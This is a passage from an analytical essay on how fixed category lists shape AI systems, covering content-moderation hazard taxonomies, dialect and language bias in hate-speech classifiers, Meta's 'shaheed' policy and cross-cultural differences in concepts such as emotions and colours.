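Much of the harm from apartheid's categories came from the laws that relied on them, and similar categories can also protect people. In the 1990s, Americans of mixed descent marched in Washington for the right to choose more than one race on the census. Many civil rights groups opposed the change because they feared losing data they needed to show discrimination and claim resources. The federal government allowed multiple answers in 1997. We therefore can't tell whether a model's concept for a racial group will hurt that group just from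 knowing that the model has it.

The comparison is closest when an institution uses a model to decide about named people. A bank that refuses loans because of a score for "stable income" classifies its applicants much as a state register would, though with narrower consequences. For a model that drafts emails, somebody would have to show that a bad concept affects anyone. To test for such effects, researchers could give a model matched CVs and see whether suppressing the concept changes its recommendations. Madsen and colleagues' steering tests did not cover decisions about people. Even a small average effect could matter if it consistently disadvantaged the same group across millions of decisions.

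Looping needs its own evidence, because people can respond only to categories they know or can guess. Borrowers already change their habits to improve their credit scores, so applicants might do the same if a bank published its model's concepts. They are less likely to react to one of 33,000 concepts they have never heard of.

Some features of the older cases carry over more directly. Bowker and Star observe that people rarely notice a classification until it breaks down or someone contests it. A legible-by-design model should be easier to contest, because its developers can publish its list of concepts, but Guide Labs' documentation does not list the 38 demographic labels. Developers also reuse lists, as ImageNet's makers did with WordNet. A team that adopts another team's concepts for a hiring model may not ask whether they suit decisions about people, particularly if the first team only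 wanted to describe web pages.

Changing a list also takes work here, though the work falls to different people. A model can relabel billions of passages without a librarian's help, so the Library's reason for keeping "Juvenile delinquents" is weaker in this case. But the developers would still have to pay for training, and every bank or hospital that had tested the old version would have to test the new one. Anyone who had downloaded the old version could keep using it, just as researchers could keep their copies of ImageNet.

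## What do content-moderation categories show about fixed lists used at scale?

Social media companies and AI developers already use software to apply fixed lists of categories to more text than people could read. These lists, called hazard taxonomies, name the kinds of harmful content a moderation or AI safety system should detect, such as threats, fraud or hate speech. As with a concept vocabulary, somebody has to choose the entries, and a model usually learns what they mean from labelled examples. Moderation has a longer record than legible-by-design models, so researchers have been able to measure whom the categories serve badly.

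### From a definition to a removed post

Suppose a platform wants to deal with bullying. Its staff name a category, "harassment", and write a definition with examples of what counts. People use the definition to label several thousand posts, and a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, learns from those labels to score new posts between 0 and 1. The staff then set thresholds for what happens to each post. The software might remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human moderator, and leave the rest alone.

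Small error rates matter at this scale. If 1,000 of a million posts are harassment, a classifier that catches 90% of the harassment and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts will flag 900 posts correctly and 9,990 by mistake. Its recall (the share of harassment it finds) is 90%, but its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is only about 8%. A higher threshold would flag fewer harmless posts but miss more harassment. And if the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts in one dialect and 1% in another, speakers of the first dialect are twice as likely to have a harmless post removed, even though the same definition and threshold apply to everyone.

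### Is bullying a kind of hate?

Hazard taxonomies differ in what they count as a separate harm. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) compares the published definitions in 17 of them. Three of the best known are the taxonomies of AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons uses to test chatbots; Llama Guard, Meta's model for checking what people ask a chatbot and what it answers; and OpenAI's moderation service.

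| List | Categories | Hate | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 12 | Yes | No |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | 14 | Yes | No |
| OpenAI moderation | 13 | Yes, with a separate category for threats | Yes, with a separate category for threats |

OpenAI defines harassment as harassing language towards any target, and hate as content that promotes hatred on grounds such as race or gender. Llama Guard's hate category covers responses that demean people for their personal characteristics. Both lists therefore count a message mocking a classmate's religion as hate. But a message telling the same classmate that everyone finds them pathetic, which OpenAI counts as harassment, has no obvious place in Llama Guard's categories. A school that used Llama Guard to count bullying would probably find very little, however well the classifier worked.

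This may be a sensible choice for checking a chatbot, because a chatbot is less likely than another pupil to bully a pupil. But the same list may not suit another job. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) found no existing list that suited their comparison of 33 safety filters. One had more than 50 categories, and another left out too much. Some had several categories for cyberattacks but put assault, drug offences and harassment in a single category. Waibl and colleagues wrote their own list of 11 categories, which includes hate speech but, again, not harassment.

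### Whose harmless posts get flagged

In a well-known 2019 study of whom moderation errors affect, Maarten Sap and colleagues examined widely used collections of posts that people had labelled for hate speech and offensiveness. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports their finding that posts with features of African American English were more likely to be labelled toxic, and that models trained on the labels reproduced the pattern. The models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English.

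The annotators were part of the problem. They were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its likely dialect. In later work, Sap's group found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. So a platform can write a fair definition and still get a classifier that treats Black users worse, because the classifier learns only from the labels.

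In 2021 Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, many of which use the same words for different purposes. One uses "queer" as an insult, and another uses it to celebrate the fight for queer rights. The researchers tested four models, two of them commercial services, on sentences in which people use a reclaimed slur about themselves or their friends. All four marked most of these harmless sentences as hateful. Accuracy ranged from about 18% to 40%, and the commercial services did worst.

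The same models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few slurs used in solidarity. If they are right, adding examples from people who use reclaimed words would help more than improving the definition of hate.

#### Five systems in eleven languages

In October 2026 Sabadin and colleagues tested whether newer systems do better. The five systems, which anyone can download, were a list of offensive words, a conventional toxicity classifier, and three guard models (language models trained to screen text for safety). They ran these on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages, most of which native speakers had written or checked. For each language they used up to 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a reply condemning a hateful remark, and about 140 hateful sentences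 without slurs, swearing or open insults.

They measured how often each system gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. They compared this with how accurately individual native speakers had labelled the same sentences, averaging their accuracy on the hateful and the harmless ones. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably lower than the native speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful.

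The two strongest systems made different kinds of mistake:

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

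PolyGuard wrongly flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hateful sentences in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. On a platform that used it, Arabic speakers would have more of their harmless posts removed and get less protection from hateful ones. Both guard models flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi, but only because they recognised so little Hindi hate speech. If a company published only its rate of wrongful removals, Hindi speakers would appear to be the best-treated group.

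Using a larger guard model did not close the gap between languages. The average score across nine languages rose from 0.65 with the smallest model to 0.81 with a larger one from the same family, but the score in Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which makes software that detects harmful behaviour in online conversations, and both co-authors have roles there. They argue that classifiers should look for what a message does, such as asking a child to keep a secret, rather than for certain words. Tuteliq works on systems of that kind, an interest they disclose. They tested only whether existing systems fall short, not whether their alternative does better. The guard models were also at a disadvantage, since their makers built them to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech. But that mismatch was the same in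 every language, so it can't alone explain the large differences between languages.

These failures came more from the classifiers than from the lists. Adding a category would not have helped, since every system was already meant to detect something like hate. A shared category name makes the problem harder to notice, because a dashboard can show a number for "hate" in both English and Arabic even though the two numbers mean different things. The same could happen in a legible-by-design model, where a concept keeps its name in every language even if the model recognises it in only some.

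### A list of things a chatbot must not say

Other harms go unnoticed because no category covers them. In an example from Egal and Taskin, a girl asks a chatbot for help with her volcano homework and mentions in passing that her arm is sore and that her mother's boyfriend loses his temper over her mistakes. They wanted to know whether any hazard taxonomy had a category for this.

The 17 lists contained 174 categories, 144 of them with definitions clear enough to classify. Of these, 104 described what a model produces, 25 described what a user intends, and 15 described the user's own condition or the effect on them. None covered a user revealing that somebody else was hurting them. Child abuse appears on the lists, but as something a chatbot must not encourage or depict. One child-safety benchmark has a category called "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability", but its definition also concerns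 what the model must not say.

Egal and Taskin then sent five invented messages of this kind to six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 replies included the sort of open, gentle question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognised the harm when a child described the abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret, but they did much worse when children mentioned their own situation in passing. The test was small, and the two researchers scored it themselves. It also can't show that the missing category caused the poor replies, since a chatbot might respond badly for other reasons or learn to respond well without the category. The audit of the lists is stronger evidence because anyone can check it against the published definitions.

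Adding the category would not be simple. Children often say that a parent shouted at them, so a sensitive classifier would flag thousands of ordinary complaints. The classifiers that Egal and Taskin examined are also meant to block or refuse, which is the wrong response to a child who is indirectly asking for help. Telling a parent could be dangerous if that parent is the one harming the child. The categories seem to reflect what companies could do with a flag and what they might be blamed for, as much as what can go wrong in a conversation.

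### One Arabic word

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps a list of people and organisations it considers dangerous. The list is not public, but Meta bases it partly on United States government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers. For years Meta removed any post that called a person on the list "shaheed", an Arabic word it translated as "martyr". Meta reasoned that "martyr" is a term of praise in English, and its rules prohibited praise of dangerous people. It believed the word "shaheed" probably led to more removals under its rules than any other word or phrase.

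The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024, explains what was wrong with the translation. The Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, found that people use "shaheed" for soldiers, for victims of accidents and natural disasters, for people killed by terrorists, and as a first name. Under its rule, Meta would remove a resident's complaint about the state of a road if the road was named after somebody on the list and its name included "shaheed". It would also remove a government's announcement of such a person's death if the announcement used the word. Meta usually allowed people to report on, neutrally discuss or condemn dangerous individuals, but made no such exception for this word. Each removal also counted as a severe violation, so people could lose their accounts sooner.

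Meta knew that the rule caught many innocent posts. It began reviewing the policy in 2020 but could not agree on a replacement, and in February 2023 it asked the Board for advice. The rule's advantage was that it was easy to apply. Software, or a moderator with a few seconds, can check for a word and a name much more reliably than it can judge what the writer meant.

The Board was about to publish its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. It delayed publication and commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word. Nearly all the posts described Palestinian casualties, and only two supported Hamas. The researchers could not see posts that Meta had already removed, so the true share supporting Hamas was probably higher. The Board therefore asked Meta, which had fuller records, and Meta replied that people's use of the word had not changed during the crisis.

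The Board advised Meta to stop treating the word "shaheed" as a violation in itself. It said Meta should remove a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack that Meta has listed. Meta had suggested six signals, including any military language, but the Board thought some were too broad. The Board also said that news reports and neutral discussion should stay up even when a signal was present.

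Some members of the Board disagreed. Terrorist groups do use the word to glorify killers, and these members thought the risk of recruitment justified a ban despite its drawbacks. Others pointed out that nobody had good data on the harm the word caused or the number of innocent posts removed, and preferred to be cautious. CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024), a statement from a group that campaigns against antisemitism online, warned that the looser rule would lead to more content supporting terrorism.

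Meta tested the proposal on real posts before deciding. Its published response, *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, records that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful posts without restricting too much speech. On 2 July 2024, Meta agreed to adopt the new rule in full. But it refused to publish how accurate its classifiers were in different languages or regions. The Board had asked for these figures so that outsiders could check whether Arabic speakers were still losing more posts than others.

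Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* reports that after the change, the Board's own analysts found 19.5% more posts a day containing the word among those with over 50,000 views. This suggests that the old rule had suppressed a good deal of widely read speech, but the news also affects how often people use such a word, and the figure doesn't show how many of the additional posts praised violence. Meta has since introduced a system that sends Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect, according to its *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025* (2025). The same update says that the company will not track how much hateful content targets each protected group.

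### A definition that changed in a day

Meta took four years to change its rule on one word, but it changed much of its hate speech policy in a single day. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) documents the changes of 7 January 2025, when the company also renamed the policy "hateful conduct". The new policy still banned insults that call people mentally ill because of, for example, their religion, but it now allowed "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". Fortune (2025) explained that users could now call gay people mentally ill, half a century after American psychiatrists had stopped doing so. The permission was still in Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy in October 2026.

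Meta said it changed the definition because people say such things in political and religious debate. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". Someone who agrees could see the old definition as the biased one, since it banned one side of a political argument. Either way, a small number of people at one company decided what billions of users could say about each other. Meta had asked the Oversight Board for an opinion on "shaheed", but it didn't ask for one before making this change.

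Even specialists found it hard to work out what had changed. Schneider, who works for a project that archives the terms of online services, listed comparisons of Black people to farm equipment among the things Meta now allowed. Meta's current policy bans these comparisons, but under "harmful stereotypes" instead of the old heading about objects.

A new definition also takes time to affect Meta's classifiers, because they are trained partly on moderators' decisions, and those from before January 2025 reflect the old rules. Counts of "hate" on Facebook in 2024 and 2026 will be based on different definitions. Developers who train a concept called "hate speech" on a platform's labels should therefore record which version of the rules the labels followed.

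### Why companies keep one list for the world

Despite these problems, people who work in moderation see good reasons for a shared list. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 of them, from technology companies, universities and civil society groups. They agreed that moderators should apply rules consistently so that users know what to expect. One pointed out that inconsistent enforcement helps scammers, who may take the risk if there is a fair chance that nobody will act for three days.

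A fixed list also makes systems easier to compare and faster to run. Waibl and colleagues could rank 33 filters only because they tested all of them on the same categories. The best small, specialised filters detected 93% to 96% of harmful requests and responses, about as many as the best general-purpose language models, and the specialised filters typically ran about five times faster. Speed matters to a company that has to check every message before a user sees the answer. But Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline cases, which cause most of the arguments over how to apply a list.

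Blackwell's participants also described problems with global rules. One said that most of the policies come from people in the United States, although most users live elsewhere. Another, who had worked in several non-Western countries, said that an intimate image in Saudi Arabia is not the same thing as one in Finland, but that the company couldn't have separate policies for each culture. Participants also said that software can reliably detect only the content that nearly everyone agrees about. One researcher said that a company that wanted everybody to agree on a taxonomy was asking for "a world without humans".

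Blackwell acknowledges that the participants were mostly Western, white and highly educated, and the low-paid moderators who apply the rules were largely absent. The participants may therefore have missed some of the ways global rules fail. Their support for consistency is also compatible with local rules, since a company can use different definitions in Riyadh and Helsinki and still enforce each one predictably. That would cost more, and the company would still have to decide how to treat a conversation between people in the two cities.

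### Classifiers that read the rules

A newer kind of classifier makes local rules much easier to implement. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that anyone can download and run. An organisation using either model gives it a written policy and the text to check. The model reasons about how the policy applies and returns a decision with an explanation. To change a category, the organisation edits the policy, without labelling thousands of new examples or retraining the model.

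A forum for gay teenagers could write a policy that lets members call themselves "queer", and a medical site could allow questions about drug doses that a general chatbot would refuse. The maker of a conventional classifier would decide both cases for everyone, whereas one that reads a written policy lets the deployer choose the categories, write the definitions and decide on the exceptions. The deployer also has to test whether the policy works as intended, which a large platform can do but the volunteers who run a small forum may not be able to. They may copy a sample policy instead, and one list would then spread as widely as before.

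The model maker still influences how the model applies a policy's words. A deployer can write "remove posts that demean people", but what the model treats as demeaning comes from its training. If it classifies African American English as aggressive or handles Arabic poorly, a better policy may help only a little. OpenAI cautioned that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every post takes a lot of time and computing power.

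Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, give some idea of how well general-purpose models follow a written list. They gave four models 13 kinds of harm, each with a one-sentence definition, and asked them to judge 300 videos from France, Italy and Sweden. Two native speakers in each country had already judged the same videos and settled their differences. The researchers measured agreement by

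κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The best model reached 0.42 on whether a video was harmful. If chance alone would produce 55% agreement, for example, this would mean agreeing on about 74% of the videos. The model's choice of main category matched the native speakers' only 29% of the time.

The models were general-purpose and worked from very short definitions, so a specialised model with a detailed policy might do better. The low agreement on categories is probably also partly due to the list, since a single video can be sexually suggestive, dangerous and harassing at once. Allowing a second category raised the match rate to 54%.

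If each deployer had its own policy, it would be harder to compare how two platforms treat harassment. But a deployer could publish the exact text given to the classifier, and users could then object to a particular sentence in it. People who used the word "shaheed" could not do this, because Meta never stated in its public rules that its usual exceptions did not apply to the word.

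## How far do concepts differ between languages and cultures?

Meta's rule on "shaheed" failed partly because "martyr" covers only some of the Arabic word's meanings. Guide Labs drew Steerling-8B's vocabulary mostly from English text, so speakers of other languages may also draw the boundaries of its concepts differently. The vocabulary might also lack a concept that those speakers use every day, or give a concept the wrong importance.

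These faults affect different parts of a concept bottleneck model, where φ scores the concepts and ψ predicts from the scores. A missing concept is a fault in the concept list, as it was for the loan applicants in a savings club. A wrong boundary is a fault in φ, which learned from examples that somebody else sorted. If only a concept's importance is wrong, the fault is in ψ. For example, a bank could keep "long residence" on its list but give it less weight in a country where most people rent and often move.

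| Fault | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | WordNet, the English database behind ImageNet, has no entry for dosa, a south Indian pancake | Ask speakers what to add, then collect examples of it |
| Different boundary | English has one main word for blue, while Italian has *blu* and *azzurro* | Have Italian speakers sort the examples again |
| Different weight | Two people condemn misinformation, one because it is false and the other because it threatens public order | Ask people to rank the concepts in that situation, then adjust ψ |

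### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

Dictionaries translate English "love" as *sevgi* in Turkish and *szerelem* in Hungarian. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) tested whether such words mean the same thing by looking at which meanings share a word in each language. Persian uses *ænduh* for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, uses *dard* for both grief and anxiety. Languages often use one word for two things that their speakers see as similar, so Persian speakers may think of grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers as closer to anxiety.

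The researchers collected cases like these from 2,474 languages and mapped 24 emotions for each of 20 language families. They linked two emotions whenever a language used the same word for both, and software then sorted the emotions into clusters. To compare two families, they used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the clusters are identical and 0 when they agree only as much as chance would produce. Suppose one family groups anger with envy and hate with pride, while another groups anger, hate and pride and leaves envy alone. The two groupings agree on three of the six pairs of emotions, because both put hate with pride and both keep envy apart from hate and from pride. Chance would also produce three agreements on average, so the index is 0.

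The average for real pairs of language families was 0.09. Anxiety was linked to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages of southeast Asia and southern China, but to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic languages. Some of the disagreement could come from the method, since sparse data lowers the index and the researchers used the same 24 labels for every language. They therefore repeated the analysis with colours, for which the average was 0.35. When they kept only the pairs of families that agreed more than chance would explain, the averages rose to 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours, so emotions still varied more than colours.

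Using one word for two concepts is only indirect evidence of how people think. English speakers use "know" for both facts and people, while French has a verb for each, but English speakers don't confuse knowing a fact with knowing a person. Jackson and colleagues also found a common structure across language families. They tested which of six qualities, including certainty and dominance, best predicted how emotions clustered. In every family they could test, the best predictor was either how pleasant an emotion is or how strongly it arouses the body. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions seldom shared a cluster, though some Austronesian languages use the same word for pity and love.

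This suggests that a broad label in a concept vocabulary, such as "negative emotion", should carry over to other languages better than "anxious" or "envious". The risk of a label carrying over poorly is probably greatest for tone labels like those Guide Labs wrote, because tone often involves emotion.

### Colours and the search for common ground

Researchers can show the same colours to anyone, which makes colour a good test of whether people divide the world alike. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared 20 languages. They found that the number of basic colour words varied but the borders between them fell in similar places, as *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* explains. However, most of the languages came from industrial societies, which might have picked up each other's categories.

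The World Color Survey addressed this problem by studying 110 unwritten languages from small, non-industrial societies. According to Kay and Maffi's *Red and Yellow*, linguists working as translators collected the data in the late 1970s. An average of 24 speakers of each language named 330 coloured chips, one at a time (*Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*). *Resolving the question of color naming universals* (Kay and Regier, 2003) showed that the colour categories of these languages resemble one another much more than chance would explain. Kay had already revised part of the original theory in *Semantic Universals in Color Terminology* (1996), accepting that languages do not add colour words in as fixed an order as he and Berlin had proposed.

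Critics point to languages that draw the boundaries between colours in different places. Debi Roberson and colleagues reported in 2000 that the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea use one word for most greens and blues, and that the boundary between this word and the next falls within what English speakers call green. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (2016), Lindsey, Brown and colleagues reported that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, had no name for many of the colours they were shown and seldom agreed on names for the rest. Even so, the researchers found the beginnings of the familiar colour categories when they analysed how each person used the words.

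One theory of the similarities is that languages divide up colours efficiently, using the same word for similar colours and different words for different ones. This works for systems of up to six colour words, but *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* reports that it fails for the eleven that English and many other languages have. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks to tell each other which colour they meant. The networks developed codes about as efficient as human colour words, although they have no human biology. Some of the similarities may therefore come from the need to communicate with a limited number of words, which would also apply to a vocabulary for AI models.

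The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that every language can express a small set of simple meanings, about 65 in recent versions, such as "good", "want", "know" and "feel", and that more complicated words need to be defined in terms of these. She defines sadness, for instance, roughly as what someone feels when they think something bad has happened. She counts "see" as universal but not colours, because many languages have no word for "colour" itself.

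Some linguists doubt that every language has all of these meanings. Daniel Everett reported that Pirahã, a language of the Amazon, has no word for "all", although Wierzbicka disputed his interpretation. Other critics object that defining a word in such simple terms loses part of what it conveys. A list of about 65 meanings is also far too short to serve as a concept vocabulary. It could still help developers describe their concepts, since descriptions in simple words are easier to translate and check.

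Researchers have compared languages using a short list of broad, supposedly universal plant and animal categories. *Symmetry in category systems across languages* (2026) cites critics who say this list omits many large categories that matter to local people.

### ImageNet's 147 kinds of dog

After its offensive "person" categories were removed, ImageNet still lacked some people's everyday things. In *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) examined the 1,000 ImageNet categories that most researchers use. They matched each category to a Wikipedia page and counted the languages that had a version of that page. Most categories had a page in 30 languages or fewer.

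Many categories were also too specific, even for English speakers. The 1,000 categories include 147 kinds of dog. Most people would call a Blenheim spaniel a dog, but ImageNet's label is "Blenheim spaniel". For 447 categories, the researchers knew what people had called the objects in the pictures, and they compared the depth of those names and ImageNet's labels in WordNet's hierarchy. People's own words averaged 8.9 levels down, and ImageNet's labels averaged 10.6.

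How specific a name feels natural varies from person to person. English speakers called a koto, a Japanese stringed instrument, an "instrument", but Liu and colleagues expected Japanese speakers to name it precisely. They also cite research in which Tzeltal Mayans used more specific names for plants than American students did. Making every label more general would therefore suit some people and frustrate others.

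To build a better list, the researchers asked native speakers of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese to choose the concepts. The team supplied 18 broad fields, such as musical instruments, from a dictionary project covering languages around the world. For each field, five people per language each suggested five to ten concepts common among speakers of their language, and the team kept the most popular of those named by at least two people. This produced 454 concepts. About a fifth were missing from WordNet, with the share ranging from 8% for Swahili to 30% for Tamil. The missing concepts included dosa, Turkish oil wrestling and the *siheyuan*, a Chinese house built around a courtyard.

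Four fifths of the concepts that native speakers chose were already in WordNet, which suggests that WordNet's main problem is not a lack of entries. ImageNet's makers could have picked many more of these everyday concepts from it. The native speakers' concepts also had Wikipedia pages in more languages than ImageNet's did, perhaps because neighbouring cultures share many ordinary things. But the instructions called for popular concepts and, where possible, a link to a Wikipedia page, which encouraged this result. The native speakers may not have been typical, because most of the workers from one of the two hiring platforms lived in North America or western Europe.

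### Why translating labels does not add concepts

Suppose Guide Labs translated the names of all its model's known concepts into Tamil. Tamil speakers could then read the list, but the model would still compute with the same concepts. If it had no concept for dosa before the translation, it would still have none. Translation can also hide a difference in boundaries. An Italian translator has to call the concept "blue" either *blu* or *azzurro*, and either name will be wrong for some of the passages the model learned it from.

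Liu and colleagues decided against using WordNets in other languages because many are translations of the English one and so lack local concepts. They also tested how much translation helps. Their models had to classify a sentence about two photographs as true or false, so guessing would be right half the time. One model, UNITER, scored 73.7% on an established English test. On pictures and sentences that Chinese speakers had supplied, it scored 62.8% when software translated the sentences into English and 63.8% when people did. Human translation recovered only one of the roughly eleven points lost, and the researchers attribute most of the rest to unfamiliar concepts and images.

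Two models that could read Chinese scored about 16 points lower when the researchers translated sentences from the English test into Chinese and kept the same pictures. All the models tested were small ones from 2021, and newer models have learned from far more pictures and languages. But even a new model that recognises a dosa may have no named concept for it.

A developer could ask a language model to write a separate list of concepts in each language, but a short Korean list could reflect how little Korean the model had read. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the number of colour words shared by several models varied across the ten languages it tested. This is probably because the models had seen different amounts of text in each language, not because some languages have fewer colour words.

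### A separate taxonomy for culture

A clock is a harmless present in most places, but in Chinese "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase for attending someone's funeral. A chatbot that recommends one may give advice that is safe but offensive. A hazard taxonomy has no obvious category for this mistake, so in *Pluralis v0.1* Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) judge each answer twice, once for safety and once for cultural appropriateness.

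The test has 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Each combines a short text, such as "Should I gift this?", with a picture, and neither is a problem on its own. Experts in each country came up with the situations, but the teams wrote the prompts in English, mostly from a few standard templates, before native speakers translated them by hand. The Korean team also rewrote 150 of them with local vocabulary and more realistic situations, which suggests that the templates had left something out.

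Safety has eight categories, which the researchers adapted from an existing industry list. For the cultural taxonomy, they started with two categories of their own, religious insensitivity and insensitivity to norms and traditions, and added others based on annotators' explanations of what was sensitive about each prompt. A language model assigned each explanation to a category or to "Other" and gave a reason. When a theme kept recurring under "Other", it became a new category. This continued until few explanations remained under "Other". The version used for scoring has eight categories, including politeness and dialect, stereotyping, and the imposition of foreign moral values.

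This is a good use of a residual category, which the researchers included to avoid imposing Western categories. But they chose the first two categories themselves, and they looked for new themes in the language model's reasons rather than directly in the annotators' explanations. An explanation that the model wrongly filed under "religious insensitivity" would never reach "Other", where someone might have noticed a new theme.

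The two scores often differed. On English prompts from Pakistan, one model scored a perfect 0 for safety but 0.41 for cultural appropriateness, where 1 is worst. That result suggests that English-speaking users need more than a vocabulary in their own language. The exact figures are less reliable, because language models did most of the scoring. For the tested models that broke the rules least often, the automated judges missed about two thirds of the violations people found.

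Raters in the same country sometimes disagreed too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. Korean raters agreed almost perfectly on English prompts and much less on Korean ones (about 0.5), though different people rated each set. The Hindi and Tamil raters in India were all Hindu, and the raters for Singapore's Malay and Tamil prompts included no one from its Chinese majority. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that one label per country cannot represent everyone in it.

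### Values that participants recognise

Pluralis can detect advice that breaks a taboo, but people may also recognise the same values and rank them differently. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents Re³Culture, a dataset of such rankings from 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants chose questions they considered realistic and important in their culture. For each question, they selected and ranked the relevant values and wrote an answer, once from their own perspective and once from what they thought was their community's. The dataset has 6,402 of these paired responses.

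One question was whether to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. A participant from Singapore and one from China both said yes. The Singaporean stressed that information should be accurate and verifiable, while the Chinese participant stressed social harm and public order. A model trained only on their answers would treat them as the same, but they might well disagree about a true report that caused a panic.

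Psychologists usually measure values with questionnaires based on broad dimensions. Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten, including "self-direction", which covers creativity, privacy and freedom of choice. Yao and colleagues thought such categories hid the distinctions people make in real decisions and would be unfamiliar to most participants. They instead offered 396 plainly worded concepts, such as "being honest and transparent" and "maintaining social harmony and stability".

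Participants' questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a real situation only about 53% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. The ranking depended on the subject. Across the four countries, people gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction on questions of law and justice (0.20 against 0.15), but much less on personal life choices (0.12 against 0.36). A developer therefore couldn't correct a model's weights by setting one number per value for each country.

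The 396 concepts came from language models, however, not from the participants. Seven models played the part of people from 22 cultures and produced 544,447 statements of value. The researchers put these into neutral English and used software to sort them into clusters. GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, named each cluster, and the names were then translated for participants. For nearly half of the statements, another concept fitted almost as well as the assigned one. Participants usually saw no more than a dozen concepts for each question, though they could add their own. How often they added one would be a useful measure of what the list lacked.

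When Yao and colleagues compared language models playing members of a culture with real people, the models showed less variety and resembled adults under 45 more than older ones. Values that matter mainly to older people may therefore be underrepresented in the 396 concepts. Language models also helped choose the questions. The researchers dropped any question on which the models' answers did not differ between cultures, so the dataset can't show how often cultures agree.

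If developers replaced the single English vocabulary with one for each country, they would still have to decide whose concepts and priorities each list should follow. For example, the dataset's quality rules let reviewers reject a participant's description of their community's values for representing "only a very small minority viewpoint". The Schwartz questionnaires did not go through this filter, and they show large differences within countries. The average gap between demographic groups in the same culture was 0.31, nearly as large as the 0.35 between cultures.

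## Could the model supply its own concepts instead?

Whoever writes a concept vocabulary has to favour somebody's way of dividing the world. A developer could instead write no list and use whatever concepts the model forms during training. Nobody at the bank would then have to decide whether savings clubs deserve a concept, because the model could form one if membership helped to predict repayment. People would still make several decisions along the way, though, and somebody would still have to put the results into words.

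### Finding concepts without a list

One option is to use the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a finished model as the vocabulary. Another is to build a concept bottleneck from patterns in an existing model, as Schrodi, Schur and colleagues did in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024). They took ordinary image-recognition networks and broke each one's internal states into a set number of recurring patterns. A simpler model then learned to classify images from those patterns, ignoring any that were weak in a given image. On ImageNet, it used an average of 21 of the 3,000 available patterns per image. It got 79.0% of images right, compared with 80.9% for the original network and 78.1% for a model whose concepts came from GPT-3.

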